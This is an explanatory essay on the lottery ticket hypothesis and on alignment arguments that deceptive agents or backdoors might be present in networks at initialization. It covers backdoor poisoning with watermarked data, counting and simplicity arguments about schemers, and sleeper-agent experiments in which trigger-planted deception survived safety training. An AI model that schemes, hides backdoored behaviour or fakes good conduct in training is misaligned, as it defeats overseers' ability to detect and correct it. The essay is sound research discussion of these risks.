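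### A race between neurons

In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) worked out how gradient descent could favour some neurons over others in networks whose neurons change during training. Her networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and sort inputs into two classes. Each neuron's incoming weights have a target direction. Early in training, this direction points roughly towards the examples of one class and away from those of the other, counting only examples that activate the neuron.

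Let a be the neuron's size, defined as the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. Let δ be the angle between its incoming weights and the target direction, G the strength of the pull in that direction, and λ the learning rate. Shortly before the loss starts to fall, the size follows

da/dt = λ G cos(δ) a.

While G and δ stay roughly constant, a grows exponentially at a rate of λG cos(δ). If two neurons start at the same size with cos(δ) values of 0.9 and 0.6, the first is e³, or about 20, times as large as the second when λGt reaches 10. As the large neurons begin to solve the task, the errors and G shrink, and the gradients become too small for the smaller neurons to catch up. The derivation assumes small initial weights, a low learning rate and outgoing weights that have already settled into their final direction.

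Pinson tested this with 250 neurons on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with airplanes and cats as one class and cars and birds as the other. With 200 images and very small initial weights, a neuron's angle at initialization predicted its final size to a large degree, and its angle at step 500, just before the loss fell, predicted it very well. Pinson plots these relationships but gives no correlation coefficient. With initial weights of a more usual size, angles early in training still predicted final size, but the exponential growth was less distinct, and it was weaker again with 2,000 images. Pinson says early prediction can't be perfect because some groups of neurons learn later than others and the target directions can change once the loss falls.

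This is fairly good evidence for a weaker version of the lottery ticket conjecture. At least in this setting, gradient descent favours neurons with lucky starting values. A lucky neuron's weights start out closer to a useful direction than those of competing neurons, and training then turns them further towards it and makes them much larger. This can happen without any subnetwork that could do the task before training.

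It is also unclear how closely Pinson's winners correspond to winning tickets, which consist of individual weights rather than whole neurons. In Frankle and Carbin's LeNet tickets, pruning had removed about the same proportion of each neuron's incoming connections. With the Adam optimizer, some neurons did keep far more outgoing connections than others, which fits Pinson's account better. Her main experiments don't rewind the winning neurons and train them alone. They also don't cover deeper networks, where the useful directions for one layer depend on what the other layers have learned.

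### Early versions of features in a toy network

Bebchuk and Shavit found a similar head start in a toy network whose features they could read directly. The network learns to answer yes if all four inputs in any of several groups are on. For each neuron and group, the researchers computed four numbers that describe how the neuron responds to the group's inputs. In a finished feature, the signs of these numbers follow a particular pattern. For example, all four are positive in neurons that push towards yes. The researchers called a neuron-group pair a near-code if at most one of its four numbers didn't fit the pattern.

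In a fully connected version with 32 neurons, 59% of the locations that became finished features were near-codes at initialization, compared with 39% of all locations. Near-codes were therefore more likely to become features, but about four in ten finished features came from other locations. Many near-codes never became features, especially in neurons that had near-codes for several features. The finished features had to share neurons without too much interference, so a location's closeness to a code at initialization only partly determined whether it became a feature.

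The toy network also provides evidence on Filan's doubts. Bebchuk and Shavit used a trained network to choose half of the first-layer weights, reset them to their initial values, and trained the sparse network alone. It rebuilt 53% of the full network's features in the same neurons, compared with 20% for a random mask of the same size. A ticket trained alone therefore recovers much of the full network's solution, but a large part of what it builds is different.

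In one run, the researchers applied a mask from the trained network to the untrained weights, keeping a quarter of the first layer. Accuracy was 85.6% before any further training and 96.3% after it, compared with 97.8% for the full trained network. This looks like the result Filan said would convince him, but the researchers explain that removing weights changed the sign patterns and created many features that the full random network lacked. They also stress that this is a small network computing logical formulae, and they don't claim that the same features would appear in other architectures.

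### Random subsets of a pretrained model

In experiments on language models, which start from pretrained weights, the choice of subnetwork seems to matter much less. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to improve small Qwen2.5 models at mathematics and at sorting lists of names. They trained only a random 1% of the weights, and repeated this with 20 different masks. Nearly all of the masks did at least as well as training every weight. Any two masks shared only about 0.5% of their weights.

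Each of these "subnetworks" was the whole pretrained model with a small trainable part. The other 99% of the weights stayed at their pretrained values and were still used. These subsets are therefore not tickets in the original sense, because the weights outside a winning ticket are set to zero. The result still counts against the idea that this kind of fine-tuning depends on one special set of weights.

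The number of adjustable weights mattered more than which ones they were. Performance held up reasonably well when as few as about 0.05% of the weights were adjustable, but fell sharply at 0.01%. The researchers suggest that each update needs to move the model in only a small number of independent directions, about 44 in the one case they measured, and that almost any large enough random subset of weights can produce those movements. The masked runs used learning rates at least 100 times higher than full training and collapsed more often. The largest model had only 1.5 billion weights.

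## What alignment writers have argued from it

If training selects a network from candidates already present at initialization, safety depends partly on what those candidates are. Alignment researcher Abram Demski argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that, under some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a network may contain deceptive agents while its weights are still random. He expected the claim to be controversial and did not work out which versions of the hypothesis imply it.

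### The argument from poisoned data

Demski compared ordinary training with a sabotaged version of it:

1. Let T be the ordinary training data.
2. A clever saboteur could build other training data, T′, that teach the network to behave the same way on T but harmfully on certain other inputs.
3. If training selects tickets, the ticket that makes T′ work is in the network at initialization, so it is also there when the network trains on T.
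4. Training on T has no reason to reject this ticket, because it does as well on T as a harmless one.

The claim about sabotage has good support. Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* describes an attack in which someone adds a few watermarked, mislabelled examples to the training data. The trained model works normally on typical inputs but reliably misclassifies watermarked ones. This is much less than deceptive alignment, because an image classifier that misclassifies watermarked pictures has no goal that its good behaviour elsewhere serves. The attack shows that a network can learn a hidden bad behaviour from data designed to teach it, which is weak evidence about what it learns from clean data.

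The third step uses the lottery ticket hypothesis, and its meaning depends on which version of the hypothesis is meant. Under Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis, the network would contain a subnetwork that could learn the bad behaviour from T′ but might learn something harmless from T. Under the strong hypothesis, some mask would produce the bad behaviour without training, but a suitable mask can produce almost any behaviour.

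Wentworth's tangent-space proposal fits the argument best. Each training example gives one equation that the change in the weights must satisfy. T′ contains all the equations from T plus extra ones for the poisoned examples, so every solution for T′ is also a solution for T. If the tangent space contains a function that fits T′, that function is also a possible result of ordinary training. But the extra equations shrink the set of solutions, and the argument does not establish by how much. The linear approximation also often describes real networks poorly. One commenter on *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* doubted that it applies to the latest language models, and another thought it did substantially worse even for simple fully connected networks.

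Demski was mainly concerned about safety methods that work like a proof by induction. For example, developers might use the current model to help supervise its next round of training. If an honest model reliably produces another honest model, the process should stay safe as long as the first model is honest. Demski argued that developers have to establish this base case. If deception is present at initialization, a method that only prevents honest models from becoming deceptive may fail even though every step works as designed.

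### Selection and construction

Wentworth, commenting on *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, said that subnetworks are no longer particularly relevant in his version of the hypothesis. The important question for safety is whether training selects a model from a set fixed at initialization or constructs one gradually.

He compared training with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards those that predict the data wrongly. A deceptive program that predicts the data correctly is a candidate from the beginning, so the method has no early period free of deception. Biological evolution, by contrast, took a long time to build anything much like an agent. If training is more like evolution, developers may be able to notice deception emerging and intervene.

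The evidence on real networks suggests that both initialization and training matter. Pinson's winning neurons had a head start at initialization, but training still had to turn them towards useful directions and enlarge them. A neuron that starts out pointing roughly the right way is also far simpler than an agent that understands its training and plans around it. None of the lottery ticket experiments found anything like such an agent in a random network.

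Kokotajlo raised two tentative objections to Demski's argument. One was that benign tickets may outnumber the deceptive one, so that the network as a whole behaves well. Demski accepted that this could supply the missing base case if the mathematics holds for the particular safety method.

The other objection was that training on T′ may make the ticket deceptive. Kokotajlo compared the ticket to a person who could be brainwashed into becoming violent on hearing a codeword. That person already exists, but is not dangerous unless brainwashed. Demski agreed that this fits the original hypothesis and would relieve the worry, but he thought it fitted less well with the tangent-space version, in which the candidate functions are fixed at the start and training only chooses among them.

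Another commenter remarked that a rock "contains" deceptive agents in the same sense, since anyone who treats a rock as a giant mixture of computations could find some that implement one. This is a fair objection to worrying about the strong hypothesis, because the deceptive agent comes from how the rock is interpreted, just as it comes from the choice of mask in a random network. The objection is weaker against the tangent-space version because gradient descent searches that space, if the linear approximation holds, and nothing comparable searches the computations in a rock. The concern then depends on how likely the search is to end at a deceptive function.

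### From present to likely

*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes Kokotajlo's summary of Demski's worry that training could select a deceptive agent. In this account, training discards the tickets that score badly and picks at random among the rest, so a deceptive ticket that scores well has "as much chance of being selected at the end as anything else". If high-scoring deceptive agents outnumber high-scoring aligned ones, training will probably produce a deceptive one.

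This counting argument depends more on how many tickets are deceptive or benign than on the lottery ticket hypothesis. The version Kokotajlo summarizes is based on the assumption that most tickets are deceptive, and his objection is based on the assumption that most are benign. No one has counted either kind in a lottery ticket experiment.

Alignment researchers have debated counting arguments mostly without reference to lottery tickets. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether training might produce schemers, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power. The counting argument is that many goals could motivate scheming, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. Carlsmith finds a looser version more compelling, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so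 the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training problems perfectly. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. If training chose uniformly among them, the network would have practically no chance of learning to add, yet it generalizes to new problems.

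Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Goldstein's group trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained with ordinary SGD scored 98.5% on test data, even though bad solutions lay close to the one SGD found.

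This result also bears on Demski's fourth step. These networks fit T and misbehave elsewhere, and SGD avoids them even though nothing in the training data explicitly rules them out. Good performance on T is therefore not enough to make a candidate likely. However, these networks failed on ordinary test examples. A network that fails only on a rare trigger could be much more similar to the intended one, and SGD's bias against it might be weaker.

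Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3, choosing a random distance along a radius gives 1/2, and choosing a random midpoint inside the circle gives 1/4. A count of possible goals likewise depends on how one lists them, and training may not be equally likely to produce each goal on the list. The post still accepts counting arguments as some evidence, though weaker the further they are from how training works.

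Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had used counting arguments, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the algorithms that produce functions, not the functions themselves. Suppose a computer reads a program from an endless tape of random bits. A given 10-bit program begins one tape in 1,024, while a given 20-bit program begins about one in a million. Short programs therefore come up far more often, even though every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Addition is a short program, and most of the functions that fit 992 sums need extremely long ones, so this way of counting favours generalization.

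One of the essay's authors answered that neural networks don't resemble random computer programs, and that a weighting that favours short programs so heavily is no longer indifferent. Hubinger said he would rather count over a network's actual weights, but that nobody understands them well enough to do so effectively. He used the formalism to show that the parody was unsound, and said the formalism was not his real reason for believing in deceptive alignment.

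Hubinger is right that a counting argument need not predict overfitting. Mingard and colleagues' findings support this for real networks, since they suggest that simple functions correspond to more weight settings. But an argument that counts weight settings has to show that schemers correspond to more of them in total than the alternatives do, not just that there are many possible schemers, and neither side showed this.

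Hubinger also cited his team's "sleeper agents" experiments, in which the team trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and then gave them safety training. The deceptive reasoning went away in small models but persisted in large ones. Another commenter objected that the researchers had planted the behaviour directly, so the result is weak evidence about deception that arises because it serves some other goal. The experiments bear on Demski's argument by supporting the idea that training may not remove a hidden behaviour once a model has it, but they don't show that training on clean data would select such a behaviour from a random network.

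### Whether simplicity favours schemers

A training bias towards simple models would favour deceptive ones if they were simpler than the alternatives. Hubinger argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that they could be, at least where the outcome doesn't depend much on the path training takes. He thought that a bias towards fast computation would work against deceptive models, because they have extra reasoning to do.

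Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of simplicity. Hubinger's is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as ordinary code, which depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many of the network's parameters the algorithm uses. Training plausibly favours algorithms that use fewer, because this leaves more parameters for other work that earns reward. He warns against a third usage, in which "simpler" means "more probable beforehand", because it makes the argument circular.

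In Hubinger's simplified picture, an AI consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and schemers differ from other models only in their goals. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training can select a very simple one. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If a network has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Replacing honesty with a one-parameter goal would then save at most about a millionth of the network.

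Even that overstates the schemer's advantage, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. The schemer and the honest model both need the concept, so they can differ in size only in how the network marks one concept as its goal. If the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer needs at most about 50 fewer parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network. It may also need extra parameters to reason about when to behave well and when to defect, which could cancel the advantage.

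Whether 50 parameters is a small advantage depends on how training rewards simplicity. If the benefit comes from freeing parameters for other uses, 50 of them hardly matter. But in Solomonoff induction each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 50-bit saving would multiply the weight by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith's estimate is reassuring only if real training is much less sensitive to simplicity than that. The general evidence that SGD favours simple functions does not settle how sensitive training is, because it doesn't measure such small differences between goals.

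Carlsmith also points out that if training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal available, a network trained to collect gold coins should end up with that goal instead. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path training takes. Belrose and Pope go further and reject the idea that a network has a separate slot that holds a goal. They expect networks to learn many context-dependent habits, which people may or may not describe as pursuing a goal. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure seems too confident, since refuting an argument for scheming does not by itself show that scheming is unlikely.

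### Other uses of the hypothesis

Hubinger has also used lottery tickets to explain double descent. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises around the size at which it can only just fit all the training data, and then falls again. He guessed, in a passage quoted in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, that at the middle size SGD has to use the whole network, including the parts that generalize badly, while a larger network has spare capacity, so SGD can concentrate on the winning tickets. This explanation depends on the lottery ticket conjecture, not just the hypothesis, and Hubinger called it speculation.

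Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, suggested that the conjecture might explain why some abilities appear suddenly during training. His example is the induction circuit in transformers, which consists of two attention heads, neither of which reduces the loss without the other. If a rough version of one head happens to exist at initialization, the other becomes slightly useful, and as SGD improves each head, improving the other reduces the loss more.

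A small model shows how this could work. Let a and b be the strengths of the two heads, and let the benefit be their product, ab. The gradient for a is then b, and the gradient for b is a. If both start at 0.01, they grow exponentially and reach 1 after about 4.6 units of time. Halfway through, each is 0.1 and the benefit is 0.01, so 99% of the improvement comes in the second half. If they start at 0.01 and −0.01, they shrink towards zero and the circuit never forms. Luck at initialization therefore matters, but the circuit only needs two weak components with matching signs, which is less than the subnetwork capable of learning the whole task alone that the full conjecture requires.

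Kokotajlo asked whether larger networks do better because they hold more tickets. Demski replied that this depends on how ticket quality varies. If quality follows a normal distribution and the tickets are independent draws, the best of N tickets is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. Going from a thousand tickets to a million raises this only from about 3.7 to 5.3. With a long-tailed distribution, the best ticket can improve much faster. Another commenter pointed out that the number of subnetworks grows exponentially with the number of weights. Doubling the weights would then raise the best ticket's advantage over the average by about 40%, even with normally distributed quality and independent draws.

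Real subnetworks overlap heavily, so these figures are only illustrative. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* adds that harder tasks may need larger tickets, which would offset some of the gain. The argument holds only if training finds the best ticket or one close to it, so it too depends on the conjecture.

Jacob Cannell proposed that a large network explores a vast number of possible submodels in parallel. He thinks that with suitable regularization (such as penalties on large weights), training approximates Bayesian inference over these submodels, increasingly favoring those that explain the data well. A researcher who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term mesa-optimizer objected that an untrained network isn't already running every submodel that pruning could extract from it. Cannell replied that training creates the submodels he had in mind. His view therefore rests on a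 claim about how training searches, not on working subnetworks existing at the start, and the existence of tickets does not establish that claim.

The most recent use concerns subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a teacher that liked owls could pass on the preference through data that never mentioned owls, but not to a student with a different base model. *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* suggests that models with the same starting weights tend to use the same sparse subset of them, so that imitating the teacher changes the same weights in the student.

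This would require a version of the conjecture in which a shared starting point determines which weights later training uses. But Cloud and colleagues proved that, for models with the same initialization, one small step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher on any training data. Their result doesn't require a special subset of weights. For language models, the shared starting point is usually a pretrained model, in which different random subsets of weights can work about equally well. The post proposes testing the idea directly by copying only the teacher's mask into a fresh network and checking whether the trait still transfers, but it reports no results from such a test.
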